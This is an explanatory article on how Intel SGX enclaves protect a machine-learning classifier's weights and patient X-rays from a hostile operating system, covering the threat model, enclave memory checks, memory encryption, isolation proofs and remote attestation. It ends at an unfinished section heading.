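# Intel SGX enclaves for protecting machine-learning code and data from a compromised operating system

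## Running a model on a computer whose operating system may be hostile

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor instructions that lets a program keep some of its code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that the rest of the machine's software, including the operating system, cannot read or change. This is useful for machine learning because the owner of a model or of private data could use someone else's computer without trusting the software that runs it. Researchers have debated how well SGX serves that purpose since the first processors with SGX went on sale.

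Intel described the design in three papers in 2013. The central one, *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution* by McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues, sets out 17 new instructions and how programs use them. The other two cover remote checks and sample applications. McKeen and colleagues trace earlier academic designs for guarding software against its operating system back to 2000, and Intel's patent application on the subject dates from 2009. SGX reached the market in 2015 with Intel's sixth generation of processors, according to lecture slides from Temple University. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel plans to drop SGX after the coming Diamond Rapids server chips.

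### What an operating system can see

Intel processors protect the operating system from applications, and applications from each other, but they do not protect an ordinary application from the operating system. They run software at several levels of privilege. Applications have the least, followed in increasing order by the kernel (the core of the operating system), the hypervisor (which divides one physical machine among several operating systems), and certain firmware. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) explains that software at any level can freely read and modify the code and data of all less privileged software.

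The kernel can access a program's data in several ways. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using page tables that the kernel writes. These tables keep programs out of each other's memory, but the kernel can also use them to find any program's data. To read that data, the kernel only has to map one of its own addresses to the same physical page (a block of 4 KB). It can also copy pages to disk when memory runs short.

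The kernel also controls when each program runs. Every few milliseconds it may stop one thread and start another, saving the processor's registers, which hold the values the stopped thread was working on. Programs read disks and send network messages through the kernel, which handles the bytes being transferred. The kernel can also instruct a device to copy main memory directly.

Encrypting data on disk and on the network does not protect it from the operating system while a program is using it. Disk encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, and network encryption against someone who intercepts traffic, but a program normally has to decrypt an image before classifying it. The pixels, the model's weights and the decryption key are then all in memory that the kernel can read. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but Costan, Lebedev and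 Devadas (2017), in *Secure Processors Part I*, judged its overhead prohibitive and gave that as the reason to look to hardware for help.

### A hospital, a vendor and a rented server

Suppose a hospital sends X-rays to a classifier trained by a vendor. The vendor runs the classifier on a server rented from a cloud company, and an attacker controls the server's operating system. The attacker might be an intruder who exploited a kernel flaw or an administrator who works for the cloud company. This example resembles one in Costan and Devadas, where users upload encrypted medical images to a cloud service for processing.

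Several things are at stake, and the parties do not all want the same ones protected from the same people.

| What is at stake | Who wants it protected | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training produced | The vendor | The attacker, the cloud company and the hospital |
| Training data, such as earlier patients' X-rays and diagnoses | Those patients, the hospitals that supplied the data, and the vendor | The attacker and the cloud company; sometimes the vendor too, if hospitals pool data without wanting to show it to anyone |
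| Inputs, the new X-rays | The hospital and its patients | The attacker, the cloud company and possibly the vendor |
| Outputs, the suggested diagnoses | The hospital and its patients | The same people |
| Correctness of the result | The hospital, its patients and the vendor | An attacker who alters the computation, or anyone who quietly substitutes a cheaper model |

Training data is exposed on the server only if the vendor trains there, although a finished model can retain traces of the records it learned from. The hospital and the vendor do not fully trust each other. The hospital wants to know exactly what code will handle its X-rays, but the vendor does not want to hand over the weights to satisfy the hospital. McKeen and colleagues had this sort of case in mind when they wrote that the owners of different secrets on one machine may distrust one another.

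### What an enclave changes

An enclave occupies part of an ordinary program's memory, and only code inside the enclave can read or change that part. The processor enforces this by checking memory accesses and encrypting enclave data that leaves the chip. Everything on the machine outside the enclave is the host, including the operating system, the hypervisor, their administrator and the rest of the same program.

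The host still loads the enclave, allots memory to it and decides when it runs. In the hospital example, the code that receives and stores encrypted X-rays can stay outside the enclave. The code that decrypts them, the classifier, and the code that encrypts the diagnosis before it goes back are inside, so the host handles only encrypted X-rays and diagnoses.

The host loads the enclave, so it can see whatever the enclave contains at the start. The vendor therefore has to send the weights encrypted, and send the key only after checking remotely that the right code is running on a genuine processor. This check is called remote attestation.

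The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For an ordinary program, it includes the kernel, drivers, hypervisor and firmware. An enclave's TCB is much smaller, consisting of the processor and the code inside the enclave. In its *Developer Guide* for SGX (2023), Intel divides that code into the supporting runtime, the developer's own code and any third-party libraries, and warns that a bug in any of them may compromise the whole enclave. Intel therefore advises developers to put as little inside as possible. This is easy for a program that guards a password but much harder for a classifier, which needs its numerical libraries and all its weights inside the enclave.

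With a confidential virtual machine, the hardware isolates an entire virtual machine from the host. Existing software can run in it largely unchanged, but the virtual machine's own operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base. McKeen and colleagues made this point in 2013 about HyperWall, an academic design. If the vendor used a confidential virtual machine, an attacker who controlled the cloud company's hypervisor would be outside the boundary, but one who broke into the operating system within the virtual machine could still read the X-rays.

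Neither kind of isolation stops information from leaking through side channels, which are effects of a computation other than its output, such as its timing and memory accesses. For example, a classifier built from decision trees follows different paths through memory for different images, so someone who sees which parts of memory it accesses learns something about the image without reading its pixels.

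### What Intel undertakes to stop

Intel's SGX tutorial (2015) gives the fullest statement of the threat model, which sets out what attackers can do and which attacks the design should stop. It assumes that hostile system software can control scheduling, read and write all visible memory, rewrite the page tables, reprogram devices, cut the power, and choose which of Intel's signed patches to install. A stronger attacker also controls the firmware that starts the machine. Against both, SGX is supposed to keep an enclave's code and data confidential, detect tampering, isolate enclaves from each other, and prevent replay, in which the attacker feeds an enclave an old copy of its own state.

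Later documents describe other limits. The *Developer Guide* leaves several problems to the programmer. Intel's tutorial omits availability from its list of objectives, while enclaive's *Threat model*, a vendor document, is more direct about this limit. Intel gives its current position on physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice about researchers who had read memory traffic with an interposer, a circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

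| Threat | Position | In the hospital example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged software reads enclave memory | Intel undertakes to stop it | The operating system cannot read the decrypted X-rays or the weights | Intel's tutorial |
| Privileged software changes enclave memory or replays old contents | Intel undertakes to detect it and block use of the altered data | The attacker cannot swap in other weights unnoticed | Intel's tutorial |
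| One enclave reads another | Intel undertakes to stop it | An enclave written by the attacker gains no access | Intel's tutorial |
| Side channels | Left to the programmer | The attacker may watch which pages the classifier uses | Intel's guide |
| Bugs in enclave code | Left to the programmer | A flaw in an image decoder could expose everything inside | Intel's guide |
| False inputs and false replies from the host | Left to the programmer | The enclave must check every X-ray and every answer it receives | Intel's guide |
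| Refusal of service | Not promised | The attacker can stop the classifier at any time | enclaive |
| An interposer on the memory hardware | Not promised | A technician with access to the server is outside the guarantee | Intel's notice |

Critics have objected most to the side-channel row. Intel's tutorial treats the side-channel attacker as a separate adversary, one who collects data on power use, cache misses, branch timing and page accesses, and states that SGX "does not defend against this adversary". In practice, whoever controls the operating system also controls the page tables and can use them to track page accesses, so the hospital faces a single attacker with both sets of powers.

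Costan and Devadas considered this a nearly fatal weakness. They argued that developers knew SGX was open to a class of software attacks but could not build their own defences, because Intel had not published enough about the processor's internals. They concluded that a security-conscious developer "cannot in good conscience rely on SGX for secure remote computation". Intel's *Developer Guide* recommends using cryptographic code that resists side channels and arranging sensitive code and data so that each block fits within a single page. This works for an encryption key, but a 4 KB page holds only about a thousand 32-bit weights, so any sizeable classifier will span many pages. What the attacker learns then depends on whether the pages the classifier accesses, and their order, vary with the image.

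A hostile host can abuse its control over what enters and leaves an enclave. According to the *Developer Guide*, an attacker can call any function that an enclave exposes, in any order and with any inputs. Unless the vendor's enclave checks who sent each request, the attacker can submit their own images and collect the classifier's outputs. The host can also falsely report that it has carried out an enclave's request. In Intel's example, an enclave requests that data be written to disk, and the attacker drops the request and reports success. An enclave that stored its only log of diagnoses this way could lose the log without detecting the loss.

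Intel has described SGX's protection against physical attacks in different ways. In its 2015 tutorial, Intel placed the security boundary at the edge of the processor package and said that anyone tapping the memory would see only encrypted data. One stated objective was that even a "skilled hardware attacker" should be unable to forge the statement an enclave uses to prove its identity. In its 2025 notice about later server processors, Intel repeats that interposer attacks are out of scope. Physical attacks on the chip itself were never in scope, as Costan and Devadas note. It therefore matters to the hospital whether the hostile administrator can only log in to the server or can also open the case.

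An enclave can protect a medical classifier's computation from interference by the host, but it does not ensure that the model is good or that the input images are unaltered. If someone slipped mislabelled X-rays into the training set, the vendor's enclave will run the resulting bad model unchanged. It will also run the model on adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err.

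### What different kinds of evidence can show

A specification shows what the designers intended and provides a standard for judging the product. Mathematical proofs concern a model of the design, so neither they nor the specification rule out a flaw in the manufactured chip. Intel's engineers checked such models while developing SGX and reported finding critical bugs early. Their proof goal for the separation between an enclave and its surroundings covered a single-threaded setting, with separate checks for instructions running at the same time.

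Benchmarks measure how much slower a given model runs in an enclave on a given processor, but a fast enclave may still leak information. Attack experiments test security directly. One successful attack shows that a guarantee failed on the hardware and patches tested, though the result may not apply to the next generation of hardware. A failed attack, or the absence of any attack, is much weaker evidence that the guarantee holds.

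A patch protects a deployed system only after its operators install it, and they don't always act as Intel's guidance assumes. *SGX.fail* surveys publicly known attacks on SGX and investigates how well updates protected real applications from the attacks that Intel could fix.

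## How the processor keeps the operating system out of an enclave

With SGX, the operating system of the hospital's rented server still manages memory and scheduling. But the processor adds its own checks when the kernel loads an enclave, when a thread enters or leaves one, and when any software looks up an address in memory.

### Reserved memory and the table of owners

When the machine starts, its firmware reserves a range of physical memory for SGX. Most of this range is the enclave page cache (EPC), a pool of 4 KB pages that hold enclave code and data. Software outside an enclave cannot read or write the range. The processor also aborts any direct transfer that a device attempts there (Costan, Lebedev and Devadas, 2017, *Secure Processors Part II*).

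The kernel decides which enclave gets which EPC page. The processor records each decision in a table, the enclave page cache map, which software cannot access. Each EPC page has one entry with these fields:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Valid | Whether the page is in use |
| Owner | The enclave that the page belongs to |
| Address | The virtual address at which the owner must access the page |
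| Permissions | Whether enclave code may read, write or execute the page |
| Type | Whether the page holds ordinary code and data or one of SGX's internal structures |
| Blocked | Whether the kernel has begun to move the page out of the EPC |

The kernel's page tables map each virtual address to a physical page. The processor keeps its own table, which records the only enclave that may use each physical page of enclave memory and the only virtual address that may map to it. The processor allows an access to enclave memory only if the kernel's mapping matches this record.

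### Loading the classifier

Four instructions build an enclave, and only the kernel can execute them. On Linux, an application requests them through the device file `/dev/sgx_enclave`, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

The kernel begins by running the ECREATE instruction on a free EPC page. The processor turns the page into a control structure that holds the enclave's virtual address range and other settings. From then on, only the processor's microcode can access that page. Microcode is the low-level program inside the chip that carries out complex instructions, including those of SGX.

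Next, the kernel issues EADD once for each page of the classifier's code and data. The processor copies the page from ordinary memory into the EPC and fills in its entry in the table. EADD fails if the EPC page is already in use, so the kernel cannot assign one EPC page to two enclaves. Some of the added pages are thread control structures, each of which specifies where a thread may enter the enclave.

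EEXTEND then adds the contents of a page to a running hash, 256 bytes at a time. The hash also covers the address and permissions that EADD recorded. The processor does not stop the kernel from loading altered code or leaving pages out, and Intel's *Developer Guide* warns that anyone may load an enclave. But altered code produces a different hash, and a vendor who sees the wrong hash can withhold the key that decrypts the weights.

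EINIT completes the hash, which becomes the enclave's measurement, and marks the enclave as ready to run. The processor rejects any EADD after that, so the kernel cannot add a page once the vendor has checked the measurement. A later extension, SGX2, lets the kernel offer pages to a running enclave, but the enclave's code must accept each one.

### Entering, leaving and interrupting the enclave

When an X-ray arrives, the part of the application outside the enclave executes the EENTER instruction and specifies a thread control structure. The processor switches to enclave mode and jumps to the entry point stored in that structure. It allows no other starting address, so the host cannot skip the code that checks a request. The processor also sets up the registers that define the execution environment, so the host cannot cause faults in the enclave by tampering with them.

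Once the classifier has encrypted its diagnosis, it exits the enclave with the EEXIT instruction. The processor then ends enclave mode but does not clear the general-purpose registers, so the enclave's code has to remove any secrets from them before exiting.

An interrupt gives the enclave no chance to do that. Suppose a timer fires while the classifier is multiplying pixels by weights, so that the registers hold some of both. With an ordinary program, the kernel's interrupt handler could read them. With an enclave, the processor first performs an asynchronous exit:

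1. It saves the registers in an area inside the enclave.
2. It replaces their contents with synthetic values.
3. It leaves enclave mode and sets the program to continue from a fixed address outside the enclave.
4. It runs the kernel's interrupt handler.

The same procedure applies to firmware running in System Management Mode, which has more privilege than a hypervisor. By contrast, Costan and colleagues note, such firmware could bypass the isolation of Trusted Execution Technology, Intel's earlier attempt at secure remote computation.

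To continue the classification, the host issues ERESUME and the processor restores the saved registers. The kernel cannot change the saved values in the meantime because they are in an EPC page. It can still leave the classifier suspended or interrupt it again almost immediately. After a page fault, the kernel also learns which page the classifier tried to access, since it has to supply that page, and attackers have used such faults to track what enclaves do.

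### How a false page table fails

The processor keeps recently used address translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). If the TLB has no translation for an address, the processor reads the kernel's page tables and loads one. SGX checks a page only when the processor loads its translation, even though the classifier may read the weights on that page thousands of times. Costan and colleagues learned this from Intel's patents; other researchers had believed that the processor checked every memory access.

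Checking so rarely is safe only if the processor stops using a cached translation once the conditions under which it approved that translation change. A processor core therefore discards its cached translations whenever a thread enters or leaves an enclave.

In the simplest attack, which works against ordinary programs, the kernel maps one of its own addresses to an EPC page that holds weights and tries to read it. The processor is not in enclave mode and the physical address is in the reserved range, so the processor substitutes a dummy address and the kernel cannot read the weights.

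Swapping two of the enclave's own pages is a subtler attack, because the enclave itself makes the access and is allowed to use both pages. Suppose the code at virtual address 0x41000, in EPC page 7, rejects requests from unknown users, and the code at 0x42000, in EPC page 9, releases a stored diagnosis. The attacker wants a rejected request to reach the code that releases the diagnosis.

1. The kernel interrupts the classifier, and the asynchronous exit empties the TLB.
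2. The kernel rewrites the page tables so that 0x41000 leads to page 9 and 0x42000 leads to page 7.
3. The host resumes the classifier, which decides to reject a request and jumps to 0x41000.
4. The TLB has no translation for 0x41000, so the processor reads the altered page tables and arrives at page 9.
5. The processor looks up page 9 in its own table. The page is in use, holds ordinary code and belongs to this enclave, so these checks pass.
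6. The table gives the page's address as 0x42000, but the enclave asked for 0x41000. The processor raises a page fault and loads no translation.

The code that releases the diagnosis never runs. The kernel can restore the correct mapping or leave the classifier stopped.

Other attempts fail other checks:

| Attempt | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| The kernel points one of the enclave's addresses at ordinary memory containing the attacker's code | Addresses in the enclave's range must lead to EPC pages |
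| The attacker builds an enclave and maps the classifier's weights into it | The table names a different owner |
| Enclave code tries to edit its own control structure | The page has the wrong type |
| The kernel marks a read-only enclave page as writable | The processor also applies the permissions in its own table |

The processor does not use encryption to keep the operating system out of an enclave. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, who designed the server version of SGX at Intel, explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021) that enclave data is unencrypted in the processor's caches and that all enclaves on a machine share one memory key.

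### Moving pages to ordinary memory and back

If the EPC fills up, the kernel has to move some pages out to make room. It cannot read the pages, so it asks the processor to encrypt them and write them to ordinary memory. Before that happens, every core must have dropped its translations for the page, or a thread could go on using a physical page that now belongs to another enclave. The kernel and the processor go through these steps:

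1. The kernel issues EBLOCK, and the processor stops loading new translations for the page.
2. The kernel issues ETRACK, and the processor starts tracking the threads that are running inside the enclave.
3. The kernel interrupts those threads, and each exit empties a TLB.
4. The kernel issues EWB. The processor confirms that all the threads have left the enclave at least once, encrypts the page, writes it to ordinary memory with an authentication code, and frees the EPC page.

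If the kernel skips a step, EWB fails.

The authentication code covers the page's contents and its entry in the table of owners. As Costan and colleagues explain, if the code did not cover the owner, the kernel could evict a page of weights and reload it into an enclave of its own, which would copy the weights out. If it did not cover the address, the kernel could swap two pages by evicting them and reloading each in the other's place. If it did not cover the permissions, the kernel could make a data page executable, which would make bugs in the enclave easier to exploit.

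An attacker could also return a page that is genuine but out of date. To prevent this, EWB gives each evicted page a 64-bit version number, includes it in the authentication code and stores it in a special EPC page called a version array. Suppose the vendor's enclave limits each customer to 1,000 queries, to make it harder to copy the model by collecting its answers. The kernel evicts the page holding the count when the count is 10, reloads it, and evicts it again when the count is 990. If the kernel then passes the earlier copy to ELDU, the instruction that reloads pages, its version number doesn't match the one in the version array and the load fails.

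ELDU may place the page at a different physical location, provided its owner, virtual address and permissions stay the same. The kernel can evict version arrays too, as long as another version array holds their version numbers. Evicting and reloading pages can considerably slow down a model that does not fit in the EPC.

### Client SGX: a tree of counters

Pages in the EPC are stored in the machine's ordinary memory chips, where someone with access to the hardware could read or change them. In client SGX, the first form of SGX, the Memory Encryption Engine handles all traffic between the processor and the protected memory. Gueron (2016) of Intel described it in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*. The engine keeps the data confidential, detects changes and guarantees freshness, meaning that memory returns the latest value written, not an older one.

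Freshness protects code as well as data. Because enclaves share a memory key, an attacker could load a forged enclave, record its encrypted pages, load the vendor's real classifier and then overwrite it in memory with the recorded pages. Without freshness, the forged code would run under the real classifier's measurement.

The engine works on 64-byte cache lines, the units in which the processor reads and writes memory. It keeps a 56-bit version number for each line and changes it at every write. To encrypt a line, it splits it into four 16-byte blocks and computes

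C_j = P_j ⊕ AES_K(a, j, v)

Here P_j is the plaintext of block j, C_j is its ciphertext, a is the line's address, v is its version number, K is a secret key, and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. Since v changes at every write, the same weight written twice to the same place produces two different ciphertexts. The engine also computes a 56-bit tag for the line,

T = h(C) ⊕ f(a, v)

where h is a keyed hash of the ciphertext and f is AES under another key, cut to 56 bits.

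An attacker who alters a line has about one chance in 2^56 of guessing the matching tag. After a single mismatch, the engine drops the data and locks the memory controller. The machine hangs until someone restarts it, and generates new keys when it restarts. Gueron calculated that an attacker who could restart the machine and try again every millisecond would succeed after about two million years on average.

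The tag alone does not stop replay, because an attacker can restore an old line with its old tag and version number, and the three will match. Keeping every version number on the chip would prevent this, but on-chip storage is expensive, so the engine keeps them in main memory and protects them with a tree of counters.

Eight version numbers and a 56-bit tag take up 504 bits and fit in one 512-bit line. The tag depends on a counter one level higher in the tree, which changes whenever one of the eight version numbers does. Eight of these counters share another line, whose tag depends on a counter at the next level, and so on. The top level takes only 4 KB and stays on the chip. An attacker who restores an old version number must also restore the counter above it and every counter above that, including one inside the processor that the attacker can't change.

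By default, the firmware reserves 128 MB for the engine. Of this, 96 MB holds protected data, and the version numbers, tags, counters and some unused gaps take up the rest. If the table of owners occupies part of the 96 MB, as Intel's patents indicate, slightly less than that is left for enclave pages.

Checking the tree also takes time, because the engine has to fetch six lines from main memory to read one line and verify it all the way up. A small cache of recent counters can reduce this to two. Gueron ran a Go-playing benchmark program on ten input files in an enclave that fitted entirely within the protected memory. The program ran 2.2% to 14% slower than without SGX, with an average slowdown of 5.5%. The engine does not hide which addresses the processor reads and writes, and Gueron stated that hiding them was not one of its objectives.

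### Scalable SGX: more memory without freshness

Designers can extend the tree by storing more counters on the chip, which increases the protected memory only in proportion to the number of counters, or by adding a level, which multiplies the protected memory by eight but adds a memory access to a full check. Going from 128 MB to 512 GB, a factor of 4,096, would require either 16 MB of counters on the chip or four more levels. By Gueron's proportions, about a quarter of the 512 GB would also be unavailable for data.

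Intel's designers had assumed that enclaves would be small, but Johnson and colleagues write that this assumption weakened when developers began to run whole applications inside them. For servers, Intel dropped the integrity tree and used the processor's general memory encryption, AES-XTS, with a separate key for SGX. Intel's support pages give a maximum EPC of 512 GB for each third-generation Xeon Scalable processor, or 1 TB for a server with two. A 512 GB EPC has room for more than 250 billion 16-bit weights.

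AES-XTS encryption depends on a block's address but not on a version number, so the same 16 bytes written to the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the machine restarts with a new key. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this encryption protects confidentiality only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief with a single snapshot of memory. Someone who watches the memory over time can tell when a value recurs. The original server design also has no tags, so the processor cannot detect altered or outdated lines.

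| | Client SGX | Scalable SGX, original design |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for protected data | 96 MB by default | Up to 512 GB per processor |
| Same value written twice to one address | Different ciphertexts | Same ciphertext |
| Software alters or replays enclave memory | Prevented | Prevented |
| Someone alters memory through the hardware | Detected | Not detected |
| Someone replays memory through the hardware | Detected | Not detected |

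Without the tree, Intel needed another way to stop certain software attacks. A server's memory system can be set up so that two addresses lead to the same physical location. If one of these addresses lay outside the reserved range, the kernel could write through it to enclave memory without triggering the usual checks. The client engine would detect the change when the enclave next read the line, but AES-XTS would decrypt the altered data without detecting the change.

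Johnson and colleagues describe two defences. Server memory has spare bits for error correction, and the processor uses one of them to mark each line that SGX has written. If ordinary software reads a marked line, the processor returns a fixed value. If an enclave reads an unmarked line, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The mark does not help when two EPC addresses refer to the same memory, since SGX writes to both, so trusted firmware tests the whole EPC for duplicate addresses at start-up, before enabling SGX.

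A test at start-up cannot catch a change made afterwards. The firmware locks the memory settings so that software cannot alter them, but the lock does not stop someone with an interposer. Intel (2025) confirmed that researchers had created duplicate addresses this way.

Servers with several processors also send enclave data over the links between the processors. Intel encrypts this traffic with a counter-based scheme that detects tampering and replay. Scalable SGX therefore detects replay on these links but no longer does so in the memory chips, where there is far more data to cover.

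Intel later restored part of the protection against tampering. An optional mode on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores stores a tag of just under 30 bits with each line, in the space for error correction. Intel (2026) lists the tag's inputs as the ciphertext, a value derived from the address, some status bits and a key. The list includes no version number, so an old line with its old tag still passes the check. Intel rates the protection against physical tampering as partial and reports none against physical replay. The tags also leave less room for error correction, which makes the memory less reliable.

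An intruder who controls only the kernel should not be able to roll back the vendor's query count on either design. A technician with suitable equipment could roll it back on a Scalable SGX server. The version numbers that protect evicted pages may not help, because they are also stored in EPC memory, which the technician could replay.

### Proofs of isolation

Costan and colleagues sketched a proof that the access checks are sufficient, by arguing that the translations cached on every core always obey the SGX rules. A core's translation cache (TLB) is empty after each entry or exit, and every translation loaded after that has passed the checks. The argument holds only if the table of owners stays unchanged while any core holds a translation that depends on it, which the eviction procedure has to ensure.

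The sketch treats instructions in the order in which they finish. Modern processors also start many instructions early and abandon some of them. The sketch does not cover abandoned instructions, but they can leave traces in the caches, and attackers later exploited these traces.

In 2017 Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues published proofs that a computer had checked, in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*. They first defined an idealised enclave machine, the Trusted Abstract Platform, together with an adversary whose powers they could adjust. They then proved that the idealised machine has three properties:

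- **Secure measurement:** enclaves with the same measurement behave in the same way when they receive the same inputs.
- **Integrity:** the adversary can influence an enclave only through its inputs.
- **Confidentiality:** if two runs differ only in the enclave's secrets, the adversary cannot tell them apart.

Together, these three properties give what Subramanyan and colleagues call secure remote execution. Finally, they modelled SGX and Sanctum, an academic processor from MIT, and proved that each model refines the idealised machine, meaning that everything the model can do corresponds to something the idealised machine can do. The three properties therefore hold for both models.

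The refinement proofs for SGX hold only for an adversary that can read and modify memory outside the enclave but does not observe the caches or the enclave's use of the page tables, a gap that Intel's own threat model shares. If the adversary could observe these, confidentiality would fail, because the operating system can tell two runs apart whenever they use different pages.

Later work on the same foundation has mostly extended the model. *Cerberus* (2022) added read-only memory that several enclaves can share, and proved that secure remote execution still holds. Sharing could save a good deal of memory when several enclaves use the same weights, since SGX assigns each EPC page to a single enclave. The implementation ran on Keystone, an enclave system for the open RISC-V processor architecture, not SGX. *Cerberus* also did not verify the compiled code, so a separate proof would be needed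 to show that an implementation matches the model.

### Gaps in the public documentation

Costan and colleagues could not complete their argument from what Intel had published. According to Intel's manual, EWB succeeds only after every relevant thread has left the enclave, but the manual does not describe how the processor tracks those threads. The researchers designed a tracking method that meets the specification and offered it as evidence that a correct method exists. They wrote that they could "only hope" the real processor used their algorithm or a better one that was also correct.

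Costan and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. The manual does not specify where the processor stores the table of owners. If the table is in cached memory, an attacker might learn something from the timing of accesses to it. Patents place the table in the reserved range, but they may describe an earlier plan rather than the product Intel sold. Costan and colleagues also could not determine whether a debugging connection that reports traffic inside the chip might expose enclave data. Nor could they determine what part the Management Engine, a separate controller on Intel machines, plays in SGX's security.

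Gueron has since published much of the missing detail about the client memory engine, and Johnson and colleagues have done the same for the server design. The microcode that performs the access checks is still closed. It also differs between processor models, so even a complete proof for one model would not automatically apply to another.

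## How a remote user checks an enclave before sending it secrets

The processor's access checks protect any code in an enclave, even code an attacker wrote. So before the vendor sends the key to its weights or the hospital sends an X-ray, each needs evidence that the right code is running on a genuine Intel processor. Remote attestation provides this evidence in a signed statement called a quote.

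### Two identities for one enclave

SGX identifies an enclave by its contents and by its signer. Costan and Devadas wrote the standard public description of these identities and the attestation that uses them.

The first identity, MRENCLAVE, is the enclave's measurement. It is a 256-bit SHA-256 hash of a log to which three of the loading instructions contribute:

- ECREATE starts the log with a record of the enclave's size.
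- EADD appends a 64-byte record of a page's position, type and permissions.
- EEXTEND appends a 64-byte record of a chunk's position, followed by the 256 bytes in that chunk.

A 4 KB page has 16 chunks, so a fully measured page adds 64 + 16 × (64 + 256) = 5,184 bytes to the log. Even loading two pages in a different order changes the hash. The log records positions relative to the start of the enclave, so the hash stays the same if the kernel loads the enclave at another address.

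The second identity, MRSIGNER, is a hash of the enclave signer's public key. The vendor signs a file containing the expected MRENCLAVE, a product number and a security version number. The vendor raises the security version number after fixing a serious bug. EINIT checks the signature, compares the expected MRENCLAVE with the actual one and records the hash of the vendor's key as MRSIGNER. Anyone can generate a key and sign an enclave with it, so MRSIGNER is useful only to someone who already knows the hash of the vendor's key.

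A hospital that checks MRENCLAVE has to approve every new version of the classifier. If it checks only MRSIGNER, updates need no approval, but the hospital will accept anything the vendor signs, including a later version that copies X-rays to disk.

### From a local report to a signed quote

The classifier's enclave cannot sign a quote by itself. It first proves its identity to the quoting enclave, which Intel wrote and which runs on the same machine:

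1. The classifier executes the EREPORT instruction, names the quoting enclave as the recipient and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data.
2. The processor writes a report containing both identities, the product and version numbers, the debug setting, the version of the processor's own security-critical code and the 64 bytes. It adds an authentication code, computed with a key that only the named recipient can obtain on that processor.
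3. The host carries the report to the quoting enclave, which obtains the key and recomputes the code. If the host altered the report, the codes differ.
4. The quoting enclave signs the contents of the report with its private attestation key. The result is the quote, which the host sends to the vendor or the hospital.

Any two enclaves on the same machine can check each other with the first three steps, in a procedure called local attestation. The hospital cannot obtain the processor's secret key, so it needs the fourth step, which provides a signature it can check with a public key.

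The hospital also needs evidence that the attestation key belongs to a real quoting enclave. In Intel's current scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), another Intel enclave on the server signs the quoting enclave's public key with a key derived from a secret in the processor. An intermediate Intel authority signs a certificate for this second key, and Intel's root key certifies that authority. The hospital checks the chain from the root key down to the quote.

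Remote attestation fails if an attacker steals an attestation key, because the attacker can then sign quotes for enclaves that do not exist. Researchers have extracted these keys through software attacks and by tapping the memory hardware.

### What the verifier checks

A valid signature shows only that some enclave exists on a processor that Intel certified. The verifier, here the vendor or the hospital, has to examine the rest of the quote:

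| Check | What an attacker could do if the verifier omitted it |
|---|---|
| Certificates and revocation lists | Write a quote on an ordinary computer, or use a key that Intel has revoked |
| MRENCLAVE, or MRSIGNER and the product number | Run an altered classifier that copies out the weights |
| Debug flag | Run the right classifier in debug mode, which lets the host read its memory |
| Enclave's security version | Run an old release with a known bug |
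| Status of the processor's firmware and microcode | Exploit a flaw that Intel has already fixed |
| Nonce, a random number that the verifier has just chosen | Send an old quote |
| Enclave's public key | Substitute the attacker's own key and decrypt the reply |

The same classifier has the same MRENCLAVE measurement with debugging on or off, so the user needs to check the debug flag separately. The nonce and the public key may not both fit in the 64 bytes that the enclave supplies, so the enclave usually supplies a hash of the two.

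### Releasing the keys in the hospital example

Suppose the cloud company's disk stores the encrypted weights, and only the vendor has the key. The vendor and the hospital have agreed on the classifier's MRENCLAVE.

1. The host starts the classifier enclave, which contains no secrets yet.
2. The vendor sends a nonce.
3. The enclave generates a key pair and keeps the private key in enclave memory. It puts a hash of the nonce and the public key into its report, and the quoting enclave turns the report into a quote.
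4. The vendor checks the quote and the hash, encrypts the weights key with the enclave's public key, and sends it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights key, loads the weights and compares their hash with one written into its code.
6. The hospital sends its own nonce, receives a new quote with the same public key and makes the same checks.
7. The hospital chooses a session key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it. It then encrypts its X-rays with the session key, and the enclave returns the diagnoses under the same key.

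The host carries all these messages and can block any of them. If it replaces the enclave's public key with its own in step 3, the hash no longer matches and the vendor sends nothing.

Step 5 benefits the hospital. The weights arrive after EINIT has completed the enclave's hash, so MRENCLAVE does not cover them. The vendor therefore puts a hash of the weights into the measured code, which lets the hospital confirm, without seeing the weights, that it is getting the agreed model and not a cheaper one.

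Operators of confidential virtual machines use the same pattern. All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) describes a key broker, a server that stores the password to an encrypted disk and releases it only after verifying the virtual machine's identity.

### What the vendor and the hospital still have to trust

Both parties must trust that Intel designed the processor correctly, kept its signing keys safe and certified only genuine chips. They must also trust Intel's quoting enclave and the enclave that certifies it, but they don't have to trust the cloud company's software.

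The vendor wrote the classifier's code and knows what it does, although a bug could still expose the weights. The hospital has only the enclave's MRENCLAVE, a 256-bit measurement. To learn what code it represents, the hospital's auditors need to read the source, compile it themselves and get the same MRENCLAVE. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always compiles to the same bytes. The auditors must also trust their compiler. If the enclave contains a general interpreter that loads a script after it starts, the auditors also have to find out how the interpreter checks the script, since the measurement may not cover it.

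Patients could not realistically carry out such an audit. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes one substitute, for a system that runs on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. The user's phone checks the server's measurements against a public log run by another company, currently Cloudflare, and connects only if they are listed. A log makes it hard for an operator to give one user a malicious version unnoticed, but someone still has to examine the logged versions for safety.

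### From EPID to DCAP

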